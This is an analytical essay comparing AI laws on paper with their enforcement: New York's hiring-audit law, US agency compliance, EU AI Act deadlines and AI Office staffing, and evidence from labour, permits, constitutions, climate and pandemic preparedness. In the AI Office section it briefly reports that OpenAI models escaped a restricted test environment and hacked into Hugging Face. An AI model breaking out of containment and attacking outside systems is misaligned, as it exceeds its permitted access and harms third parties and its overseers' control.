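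These inputs are crude because people can also complain online, some of the 17 problems may not have been violations, and a missing audit is easier to recognise than a flawed one. Better administration could raise the expected penalty above the cost of the audit in this example. If every complaint reached the department and its staff recognised half of the violations, the chance would rise to 5% and the expected penalty to about $27,000. To reach the same expected penalty through fines alone, the city would have to raise the maximum from $1,500 to $51,000 a day.

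Some companies obey laws out of caution or concern for their reputation, not just to avoid penalties. Wright and colleagues found an employer that had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't apply to its software. An employer like that may comply even if it is very unlikely to be fined.

### Few penalties, or few inspections?

The department replied to the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. In principle, this is a fair objection to judging a law by its fines. If nearly every company obeys, a competent regulator will have hardly anyone to punish, and many fines might be a sign that the law is failing.

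We can't judge how many companies are breaking the law from the number of fines unless we also know the number of inspections. Suppose inspectors choose companies at random and find no violations. After five inspections, up to 45% of all companies could still be breaking the law, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 inspections, the figure is unlikely to be above 3%.

Inspectors also have to recognise violations. If they noticed only one in 17, 100 inspections without a finding would be compatible with about half of all companies breaking the law, so someone independent should repeat a sample of the inspections. The department examined all 32 companies on its list, yet its result looked quite different from the state's. If each of the 17 potential problems belonged to a different company, more than half of the 32 had a potential problem.

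Neither review has much information about employers that published nothing. To estimate compliance among them, the department would need to choose some at random and ask what software they use and how much weight they give its output. Until it does, we can't infer much from the lack of evidence of widespread violations, because hardly anyone has looked for them.

The city has since given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Sam Levine, the commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* credits the research division with helping to recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers. That case was about wages, but it suggests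 that the department can handle complex investigations when it has analysts. Levine wants to use existing laws to address harms from AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

A count of policy documents would miss all of this but include New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may be useful, but the new staff are more likely to change an employer's chance of paying a fine.

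### When governments regulate themselves

Many AI policies place duties on public agencies instead of companies. Agencies can rarely be fined, so their compliance depends a good deal on whether they have the staff and leadership to carry out those duties.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how far the United States government had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act, all of which were legally binding. Using public information, they could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they checked for a required inventory of AI uses had not published one, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

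As in New York, some agencies may have done work that outsiders can't verify because it wasn't published. But the inventory rule also required publication, and evidence that an agency used machine learning rules out the most innocent explanation for a missing inventory, that the agency had nothing to list. In an earlier white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, the same researchers concluded that the failures suggested "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap".

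These findings are out of date. Stanford HAI's follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined newer duties under President Biden's executive order on AI and a related memorandum. It checked whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published compliance plans, and it described the record under the earlier directives as "weak and inconsistent". President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the month the paper came out, so anyone who wants to know what agencies must do now has to consult the current instructions.

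Local government has similar trouble. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another audit by the New York State Comptroller, of how the city governs its own AI. The Comptroller criticised, among other things, the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both.

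### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Only some of the AI Act's duties apply so far. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
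| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
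| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The bans appear on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and National Law Review describes the postponement for hiring, credit and similar uses. The Article 9 duty to test hiring software against thresholds is therefore a year away. This duty is the nearest European equivalent to New York's bias audit. Certain organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they use it, but that duty is a year away too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is still collecting comments on the form these organisations will have to fill in.

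A delay can improve enforcement if governments use the time to hire people and finish the technical standards. It also gives companies another 16 months to sell hiring software without meeting these requirements, although the Act's text already sets them out in full.

### National authorities

National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and a notifying authority, which supervises the bodies that certify products.

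By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine member states had designated both authorities, 12 had appointed only one or had proposals pending, and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's site about the Act. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), from the Danish newspaper B.T., reported in August that Denmark hadn't yet designated its national supervisor and that Danes had no domestic route for complaints. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says the Commission may open formal proceedings against countries that miss the deadline.

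CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much more encouraging count, based on lists that member states sent to the Commission. The law firm sees a risk of fragmentation in having so many bodies. Many of them are probably regulators that already inspect other products and will now have to cover the AI in those products. Such a regulator can be on the list without employing anyone who knows how to test a model, so the number of authorities is as poor a guide to enforcement as the number of laws.

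Article 70 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources. But "adequate" is a broad standard, and a finance ministry and a regulator may read it differently. It would be useful to know how many inspectors each authority has working on AI, how many systems they examined last year and what they found.

### The AI Office

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A second article, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

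For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine is €300 million. A 1% chance of paying that much is an expected cost of €3 million, several times the largest annual fine in the New York calculation. High fines can therefore partly make up for a low chance of detection, but only if companies believe that the Commission would impose them on a large American developer.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the unit responsible had 36 people in July, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September. That isn't obviously too few. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind, so the unit would have at least two staff for each. New York's department, by contrast, has to watch every employer in the city that might use hiring software.

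Whether 36 people are enough depends on their workload. If a thorough evaluation of one model takes five people three months, seven teams of five doing nothing else could complete 28 a year. If 15 companies each released four models a year, there would be 60 to evaluate, and the AI Office would have to accept the companies' own results for more than half of them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus has also expanded the office's enforcement role, which adds to the work.

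The office faced a difficult case almost at once. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New York Times described this as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Hiring more staff wouldn't remove that exemption.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. These requests are a modest form of enforcement, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Investigations take time, so it would be unreasonable to expect large fines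 within four months of the powers taking effect, but the requests alone don't show whether the companies are complying.

Funding for government work on AI varies widely between countries. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The American counterpart was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) quoted one critic who called $10 million "inadequate" and another who blamed Congress and the White House for neglecting "the suffocation of NIST".

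These early sums show only how unequal the starting points were. Neither institute was set up as a regulator with power to fine companies, so even a generous budget would raise a developer's expected penalty only if an enforcer used the institute's results. It's also hard to judge a budget without knowing the salaries it has to cover. Axios reported that agencies already struggled to attract engineers from Silicon Valley, and a regulator that can't hire people able to test a model may have to rely on the company that made it.

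Three European campaign groups raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Several researchers and two members of the European Parliament also signed it. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. A developer that understated its computing power might stay below the Act's threshold for systemic risk and avoid the strictest duties, much as a New York employer can avoid an audit by saying that its managers make the decisions.

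## How far do written law and practice differ in other fields?

New York's hiring law is a single case. In several older fields, researchers have measured what the law says (*de jure*) and what happens in practice (*de facto*) separately across many countries. Their results show how often countries with strict written laws are also strict in practice.

### Strict labour codes and few inspectors

Kanbur and Ronconi (2018), in *Enforcement matters*, compared how strict countries' employment laws are with how much effort their governments put into enforcing them. They measured strictness with an index based on World Bank data on legislation. No single source covered enforcement, so they compiled the number of labour inspectors in 197 countries and territories from government websites and reports by the International Labour Organization and the US government.

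Kanbur and Ronconi also compared countries' penalties for underpaying workers, using a hypothetical offence in which an employer with a clean record pays one employee 20% less than the minimum wage for a month. The average fine, taking the midpoint where a country sets a range, was $1,171. Almost a quarter of countries also allow a prison sentence.

They then ranked countries on both measures, with higher numbers for stricter law and stronger enforcement, and fitted a line:

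enforcement rank = 130.7 − (0.53 × strictness rank)

On the fitted line, a country ranked 100 places above another for strictness is 53 places below it for enforcement. Because both measures are rankings, the slope should be close to the correlation between them, about −0.53. The square of this is 0.28, so strictness accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in enforcement. Many countries don't fit the pattern, but anyone who took a strict code as a sign of active enforcement would be wrong more often than right.

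The enforcement measure has a weakness. The penalties in it are the ones written in the statutes, so part of what Kanbur and Ronconi call enforcement is itself text. The inspectors are real, but their number doesn't show how many firms they visit. Ronconi and Raphael (2024), in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World*, give both figures:

| Countries by income | Inspectors per 100,000 workers | Inspections a year per 100,000 workers | Typical fine for breaking the minimum wage |
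|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.25 | 10.3 | $128 |
| Lower-middle | 5.38 | 372.2 | $264 |
| Higher-middle | 9.84 | 623.9 | $1,360 |
| High | 12.23 | 1,378.0 | $2,194 |

Rich countries have about ten times as many inspectors per worker as the poorest countries but carry out more than 130 times as many inspections. Each inspector in a rich country therefore seems to do about 14 times as many inspections. That figure is rough because the averages may not cover exactly the same countries, but counting inspectors clearly understates the difference in inspections.

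The gap between law and practice affects most workers in poorer countries. In 2019, employers made no social security contributions for 71.6% of employees in low-income countries and 51.2% in middle-income countries.

Researchers who ignore enforcement can also draw the wrong conclusion about what laws do. A 2004 study by Botero and colleagues linked stricter labour laws to worse labour market outcomes. The study had more than 3,300 citations by January 2024 and influenced labour reforms in developing countries. When Kanbur and Ronconi repeated the analysis with a measure of enforcement, the harmful effects tended to disappear.

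### Why governments pass laws they don't enforce

Enforcement costs money, so a government may prefer to pass a law and ignore violations. Voters also notice a new law more easily than a cut in inspections. Ronconi and Raphael cite research on post-Soviet countries, where policymakers seem to have thought weakening enforcement was a safer way to deregulate than removing workers' legal rights, which might cause protests.

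Former colonies of France and Spain tend to have stricter labour codes than former British colonies but enforce them less. A country can copy another's laws much more easily than its system of inspection. AI laws could also be poorly enforced if governments copy the European Union's AI Act without paying for staff to apply it.

The comparison with AI has limits. Ronconi and Raphael think written law could be a reasonable proxy for actual regulation when researchers compare only developed countries, and rich countries have written much of the AI law discussed so far. But labour law is in one respect easier to enforce than AI law, because underpaid workers, like New York's unpaid freelancers, can often tell that something is wrong.

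More inspection usually seems to improve compliance. Studies in Argentina, Brazil and Costa Rica found this, but those in South Africa and Peru found no effect. In Peru, where small firms face lighter rules and lower fines, some firms may have responded to inspection by cutting staff to qualify as small. An AI law that applies only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power gives companies a similar reason to stay below the threshold.

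Most of this evidence is weak on cause and effect, because governments may send inspectors where they expect trouble. Ronconi and Raphael consider a California study the most solid. It compared 400 firms that inspectors had chosen at random for safety visits with 400 that were eligible but not chosen. Safety improved at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs.

Inspectors in poorer countries also mostly visit registered firms, where violations are less common. In Burkina Faso, the average inspected workplace has 21.5 employees, while most workplaces have between two and five. New York's department similarly reviewed only companies that had published an audit.

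### Official times and actual permits

The World Bank's *Doing Business* project ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a company. It relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries in 189 countries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). They reported, for example, how long the official procedure for a construction permit should take. The Bank also asked firms about their own experience in separate surveys.

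*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the legal times for operating licences, construction permits and imports with what firms reported, and found that the legal times were a poor summary of those reports. An earlier study of African countries, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), found the official measures "virtually uncorrelated" with firms' answers.

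Both studies explain this by distinguishing rules from deals. Under a rule, two firms that apply for the same permit get the same treatment, while under a deal the result depends on whom the firm knows or pays. Suppose a permit officially takes 120 days, but a well-connected builder gets one in 15 days and another builder waits 225. Their average wait is 120 days, even though neither builder waited close to that long.

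Stricter rules can widen the gap between law and practice. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues found that the gap grew with the official burden. When a procedure is long, firms gain more by avoiding it and officials have more opportunities to offer a way around it. Firms that avoid the official costs still pay for doing so. Firms reported more consistent treatment where government institutions were more capable.

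The two sources might also disagree for other reasons. The lawyers described a standard case, while firms differ in size, location and what they want to build. Firms can report a waiting time only for permits they applied for, so the surveys miss anyone put off by the procedure. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, mention an external audit of Chile's *Doing Business* ranking in 2018, and the World Bank closed the project in 2021 after an investigation into irregularities in its data. But the African study dates from 2010, so the irregularities in later editions can't explain its result.

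AI companies mostly face duties they might prefer to avoid, whereas firms want permits. The closest parallel to a permit is certification before sale. Kar and colleagues point out that official measures are based on the assumption that agencies check applications before approving them. Relying on a certificate for an AI system requires the same assumption.

### Rights promised and rights respected

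Law and Versteeg's *Sham Constitutions* (2013) applied the same idea to governments' promises to their own citizens. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, describe the method. Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions that 188 countries had adopted between 1946 and 2010 and recorded which of 15 rights each one promised, including free expression, fair trials and education. They then gave each country between zero and one point for how well it respected each right in practice, and calculated:

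score = points for the rights the constitution promises ÷ number of rights it promises

A score of 1 means the government keeps every promise. Countries that promise a great deal and deliver little get the lowest scores. I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012), a post in which Law introduces the study, reports that Sudan had the worst record, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda, whose constitution a local law lecturer had just called "an elaborate farce", wasn't among the worst 25.

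The score measures the share of promised rights that a government respects, so a government can score well by promising few. A country that promises 15 rights and fully respects six scores 0.40, while one that promises four and respects three scores 0.75, although people in the first country can rely on twice as many constitutional rights. An audit under Illinois's AI law has the same weakness, since it checks developers against frameworks they write themselves.

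Gutmann and colleagues criticise Law and Versteeg's data on practice. Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources and, for some rights, decide what counted as compliance, such as how high a literacy rate shows that a government respects the right to education. A poor country could fail that test even if it spent all it could on schools.

Gutmann and colleagues built a newer measure covering 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. For each rule, a country gets 1 if its constitution contains the rule and the government follows it, 0 if the government breaks it, and 0.5 if the constitution doesn't contain it. Their evidence on practice still comes from experts' answers, though to fairly specific questions. When the same project asked experts simply whether governments respected the constitution, some rated countries for years before they were independent.

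On the newer measure, compliance with constitutions has risen over the long term, mostly around 1990, when the Cold War ended. It is also higher where the constitution allows a leader who violates it to be dismissed. The gap between text and practice can therefore narrow, and the text may help if it gives somebody the power to act.

Whether governments respect a right may depend on who defends it. In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture had reduced it. In other work they suggest that rights to form trade unions or political parties are more effective. Linos, reviewing their 2020 book, explains that such rights have "built-in advocates", organisations with a reason to enforce them, whereas a person tortured by the police may have nobody to do so.

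Constitutions bind governments, so the closest comparison is with AI rules for public agencies. But the point about advocates also applies to companies. If a studio used AI to copy an actor's voice, a union might notice and could afford to sue. Job applicants rejected by a program usually have no such organisation to act for them.

### Women's rights and the environment

The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2024* scored 190 economies from 0 to 100 on their laws, on the institutions and procedures that support those laws, and on experts' opinions of how far women enjoy their rights in practice. The average was about 64 for laws, just under 40 for supporting institutions and about 66 for experts' opinions. Togo's laws gave women about 77% of the rights men had, but the country had only 27% of the systems needed to put those laws into effect.

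The laws look well ahead of practice when the Bank measures practice by institutions, but not when it relies on experts' opinions. This may be because women can enjoy a right through custom or their own bargaining power even where no agency protects it. The experts, often lawyers in large cities, may also see too little of how poorer women live.

Equal pay shows what the institutional score adds. Of the 190 economies, 98 had laws requiring equal pay for work of equal value, but only 35 had pay transparency measures or a way to enforce equal pay. A woman who can't find out what her male colleagues earn will struggle to use such a law, much as rejected applicants struggle to use New York's hiring law.

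The UN Environment Programme's *Environmental Rule of Law* (2019) reported that the number of environmental laws had grown 38-fold since 1972, but that weak implementation and enforcement remained one of the main obstacles to protecting the environment. By 2017, 176 countries had a general environmental law. A 2023 follow-up described further legal progress but still found enforcement lacking.

Unlike the labour study, the 2019 report doesn't score each country's enforcement for comparison with its laws. It relies largely on examples, so it can't show whether countries with more laws enforce them better or worse. Environmental agencies have an advantage over AI regulators because they can often measure pollution from outside a factory, while an AI regulator usually needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

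### When rules grow faster than the staff

In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (2024), Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues studied environmental and social policy in 21 developed democracies over more than 40 years. They argue that democracies produce more policies than they can effectively implement, because politicians gain more from responding to public demands with new policies than from paying for the officials who carry them out.

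Officials then have to choose what to neglect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink, in *How policy growth affects policy implementation* (2024), call this "policy triage", after the way emergency doctors decide which patients to treat first. An agency might answer complaints that could reach the newspapers and postpone routine inspections whose absence nobody would notice for a year or two.

As a result, a new rule can weaken the enforcement of old ones. Suppose an agency has ten inspectors who each work 1,600 hours a year, and it enforces 20 rules that need 800 hours each. Its 16,000 hours are just enough. Parliament then adds five AI rules that need the same amount of work, without adding staff:

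| | Hours for each old rule | Hours for each new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new rules | 800 | none |
| Inspectors divide their time equally | 640 | 640 |
| The new rules get all the time they need | 600 | 800 |

The AI rules have increased the number of rules by 25%. If ministers insist on full enforcement of them, inspectors will have 25% less time for each of the old rules. The agency would need two and a half more inspectors to avoid this. Without them, a company that breaks an old safety rule is less likely to be caught than before, even though the rule hasn't changed.

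Knill, Steinebach and Zink argue that how an agency responds to overload depends partly on whether politicians can shift the blame for failures onto it, whether it can obtain extra resources, and how committed its staff are to making up for shortages. Politicians who can't shift the blame have more reason to fund the agency properly. In the study of 21 democracies, the gap between workload and capacity was smaller where the officials who draft policies worked closely with those who apply them.

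Some evidence from labour inspection suggests that good administration matters. Ronconi and Raphael report that countries with more professional and independent civil services put more effort into enforcing labour law. In the 1990s, the Dominican Republic began recruiting inspectors by competitive examination and gave them secure jobs, and the number of inspections rose significantly.

Researchers who study overload measure the growth of policy largely by counting policies, regardless of how much work each one creates. Some new rules save work. For example, if an AI law made companies keep test records in a standard format, inspectors could get through more cases in the same time. The evidence about neglect also comes partly from officials, who have an interest in saying that they need more staff.

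How much of this applies to AI depends on who enforces the AI rules. The EU's AI Office is a new unit with its own staff, so its work need not take time away from enforcing older rules. That is more likely to happen at existing product regulators that take on AI as well. A medical device inspector who has to learn how to check diagnostic software may have less time for pacemakers, unless the health ministry pays for another inspector.

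## Do places with more laws or plans get better results?

*National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Climate Policy, 2018) reports that after the Paris Agreement, national targets covered 89% of the world's emissions, and national laws or strategies covered more than two thirds. It also calls this action "insufficiently stringent". Researchers can check whether the laws made a difference because they have yearly estimates of most countries' emissions. Health researchers got a similar chance when COVID-19 tested every country's preparations at about the same time.

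### What each climate law seems to achieve

The best evidence for counting comes from Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*. They compared 1,092 laws on cutting emissions with emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. The laws come from a worldwide database in which about 40% of entries are acts of parliament and the rest are executive orders or policies of similar importance.

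Their model looks like this:

log(emissions ÷ GDP) = (a × recent laws) + (b × older laws) + controls + country effect + year effect

Recent laws are those from the previous three years. The country effect removes anything about a country that stays the same, such as how sunny it is, and the year effect removes worldwide changes, such as cheaper solar panels. The controls include income, the business cycle, temperature and the rule of law.

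Each recent law was associated with a 0.78% fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, and each older law with a 1.79% fall. A country with ten older laws would therefore emit about 16% less than without them (e^(−0.0179 × 10) = 0.84). Eskander and Fankhauser estimate that climate laws prevented 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year. The laws offset only about a third of the growth in emissions since 1999.

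Acts of parliament account for most of this fall. When Eskander and Fankhauser separated the two kinds of law, each older act was associated with a fall of 2.49%. The figure for executive orders was 0.34%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. More than half of the items in the database are executive orders.

The rule of law seems to matter too. In another version of the model, an older law cuts emissions by 2.43% in the country with the strongest rule of law but by only 0.27% in the country with the weakest. But the size of this gap is partly built into the model, which multiplies each law by the country's rule-of-law score. A law in a country scoring 0.9 must therefore have nine times the effect of one in a country scoring 0.1, regardless of the data. This version also fits the data no better than the original, which uses a plain count of laws and treats the rule of law separately.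 Each explains 21.4% of the variation within countries over time.

In the original model, a 0.1 increase in the rule-of-law score was associated with a drop of about 6% in emissions per unit of GDP, as large as the drop associated with three or four older laws.

### Confounding

Countries that pass more laws also differ in other ways, some of which affect emissions, a problem called confounding. The country effect accounts for differences that never change, but not for those that develop over time. Voters may become more worried about the climate, for example, and then both elect politicians who pass climate laws and buy smaller cars.

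Suppose each law cuts emissions per unit of GDP by 1%. Rich countries pass ten laws each, and their emissions would have fallen by 12% anyway as heavy industry moved abroad. Other countries pass four laws each, and their emissions would have fallen by 6% anyway. Emissions then fall by 22% in the rich countries and 10% in the others. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the rich countries had six more laws and a fall 12 percentage points larger, and would conclude that each law cuts emissions by 2%, twice the true figure.

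Something like this may have happened in the climate study. When Eskander and Fankhauser analysed industrialised countries and the rest separately, each older law went with a fall in emissions of 0.83% in the first group and 0.97% in the second. Both figures are about half the 1.79% for all countries together, though an overall average would normally lie between the averages for the two groups. The larger figure probably includes some of the difference between the groups. On the smaller figures, ten older laws would cut emissions by 8% or 9%, not 16%.

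Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the variety of laws and the delay between a law and its measured effect make a spurious link between laws and emissions unlikely. The variety isn't much of a safeguard, since public concern about the climate could produce carbon taxes, building codes and forest laws alike. The delay helps more, because this year's emissions can't have caused last year's law. But a longer trend could still explain both. For example, legislators may find it easier to pass a law against coal when the coal industry is already shrinking.

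### Density and intensity

*Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2012), the final version of a study of clean-air rules in 24 democracies, found no consistent link between the rules and emissions. The study measures the density of the rules (how many there are) separately from their intensity (how strict they are and how much they apply to). A government that introduces a tax on sulphur in diesel increases density. If it then raises the tax, or extends an emission limit from large power plants to small ones, it increases intensity.

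Knill and colleagues had no common scale on which to compare a tax with an emission limit, so they measured strictness by counting changes. Each tightening added one point to a country's intensity score and each loosening took one away. A government that lowered a limit by 5% gained one point, the same as a government that lowered it by 90%.

The density and intensity scores were so closely correlated that the researchers had to analyse them separately. This correlation is a point in favour of counting, because it means countries with more clean-air rules had also tightened them more often.

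The first analysis found the expected link with pollution. Each extra point of intensity was associated with about 0.55% less sulphur dioxide per unit of GDP and 0.30% less nitrogen oxides. But the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the previous year's emissions, and again when they compared yearly changes in rules with yearly changes in emissions. They suggest differences in how well governments implemented the rules, which they didn't measure, could be the "missing link".

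Eskander and Fankhauser's published checks don't include either of these tests, so their result might not hold under them. But the tests can miss the effects of slow policies. If a law gradually closes old power plants over ten years, the change in any one year may be too small to detect.

### The Index of Climate Policy Activity

Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, tried to measure intensity more fully. Their Index of Climate Policy Activity counts a country's policy instruments and weights each one by six elements of its design.

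| Element | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Objectives | How ambitious the policy's goals are |
| Scope | Whom and what the policy applies to |
| Integration | Whether the policy belongs to a wider package |
| Budget | What the government spends or makes others pay |
| Implementation | How officials are to put the policy into practice |
| Monitoring | How anyone is to check on progress |

Suppose a scorer rates each instrument from 0 to 1 on each element, averages those ratings, and adds up the averages to get a country's weighted index. Country A has ten instruments that average 0.2, for an index of 2.0, while Country B has three that average 0.8, for an index of 2.4. Country A has more than three times as many instruments as Country B but a slightly lower index.

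Schaffrin (2013), which presents an earlier version of the index, explains the choice of elements. Ambitious goals, a wide scope and a large budget all create losers, who lobby against them, so a policy that still has these features when it becomes law must have had strongly committed supporters. The argument is plausible, but a government can be committed to a policy and still spend a large budget badly. The researchers tested the index on energy policy in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2010 and checked the results against expert ratings and case studies. Agreement with experts shows that the index describes policy well, but it doesn't show that a high score leads to lower emissions.

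This work is also slow. *Climate Policy Ambition* (2022) notes that data on how strict policies are is difficult to gather, especially for many countries over long periods. This is one reason researchers continue to count.

### 63 large cuts in emissions

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, worked backwards from falls in emissions to policies, whereas most studies start with a policy and look for its effect. They used machine learning to search for sudden, lasting falls in emissions, called breaks, in the buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors of 41 countries. A fall counted only if comparable countries didn't have one too, after allowing for income, population and weather. They then searched a database of about 1,500 climate policies for any that a government had adopted or tightened within two years of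 the break.

They found 69 breaks, with an average fall of 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. The method can detect only large effects, with a minimum of between 4.5% and 13%. If a typical law cuts emissions by 1% or 2%, as Eskander and Fankhauser's figures imply, it would leave no visible break. Ten such laws spread over 20 years might not leave one either, although together they would matter a good deal. Dividing 63 by 1,500 therefore doesn't show that only 4% of climate policies work, which is the reading Anthropocene Magazine's *Most climate policies flop but a handful of winners could actually close* (2024) put in its headline.

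The two studies are therefore compatible. Many laws may each have a small effect, while a few combinations have a large one.

About 70% of the matched breaks had two or more policies near them. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government introduced a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013. Earlier research had attributed most of the fall to that price. Stechemesser and colleagues point out that the government had also announced that it would end coal power, tightened air pollution standards and supported renewable energy.

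Most types of policy had larger effects in combination. Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, were associated with a fall in emissions of about 32% as part of a mix but 13% alone. One policy can close a loophole left by another. For example, efficiency standards for new cars don't cover old cars and make driving cheaper, whereas a fuel tax affects every driver. Taxes were the main exception, as they were associated with large cuts even on their own.

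The evidence that emissions fell is stronger than the evidence about which policies were responsible. The database holds about nine policies per sector in each country over 25 years. If governments had adopted them at random times, about 80% of dates would have at least one policy within two years before or after. Stechemesser and colleagues matched 91% of the breaks (63 of 69) to policies, which isn't much better than chance. Chance alone would also put two or more policies near most of the matched breaks. This is a rough calculation, and it overstates the role of chance if governments adopted policies in bursts with long gaps between them. The larger effects of policy mixes are better evidence that combinations matter, though Stechemesser and colleagues can't rule out that one policy in a mix caused most of the reduction.

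The number of policies also doesn't show how strong they are, since a carbon tax of $1 a tonne adds as much to the count as one of $100 a tonne. About 13% of the policies for the electricity sector in developing countries put a price on carbon or fuel, but none of the breaks in that sector followed such a policy. OECD's *What works* (2025) explains that this is partly because the prices were too low.

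### Pandemic plans and COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit first published it in 2019. That edition ranked the United States first, and more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

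*Global Health Security Index Scores are associated with Covid-19 Pandemic Health* (Boyd, Baker and Wilson, 2024) summarises several early studies in which countries the index rated as better prepared seemed to have more cases and deaths. One found that the index had "no explanatory power".

There were two good reasons to doubt these results. Countries with better laboratories and records find more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss more of theirs. Rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations, and COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people.

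Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. To deal with missing records, they used estimates of excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would have been normal. To deal with age, they calculated a ratio:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

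Suppose two countries each had 2,000 excess deaths per million people. At American rates for each age group, the first country, which has many pensioners, would have had 4,000, and the second, which has a young population, would have had 1,000. The ratios of actual to expected excess deaths are 0.5 and 2, so by this measure the first country did four times as well, even though both had the same excess death rate.

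Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, a weak tendency for countries with higher scores to have more excess deaths. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. This link remained when the researchers controlled for income.

The index includes far more than plans, and its parts did not predict deaths equally well:

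| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| National emergency preparedness plan | −0.23 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |
| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |

Judging by the squared correlations, having a plan accounts for about 5% of the variation in deaths, while government effectiveness accounts for 36%. Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they set a stricter standard than usual for statistical significance, and having a plan didn't meet it. The correlations in the table aren't adjusted for income, so part of the 36% may reflect wealth. Still, the index's success is poor evidence for counting plans, because much of its predictive power came from its measures of how well a country is run.

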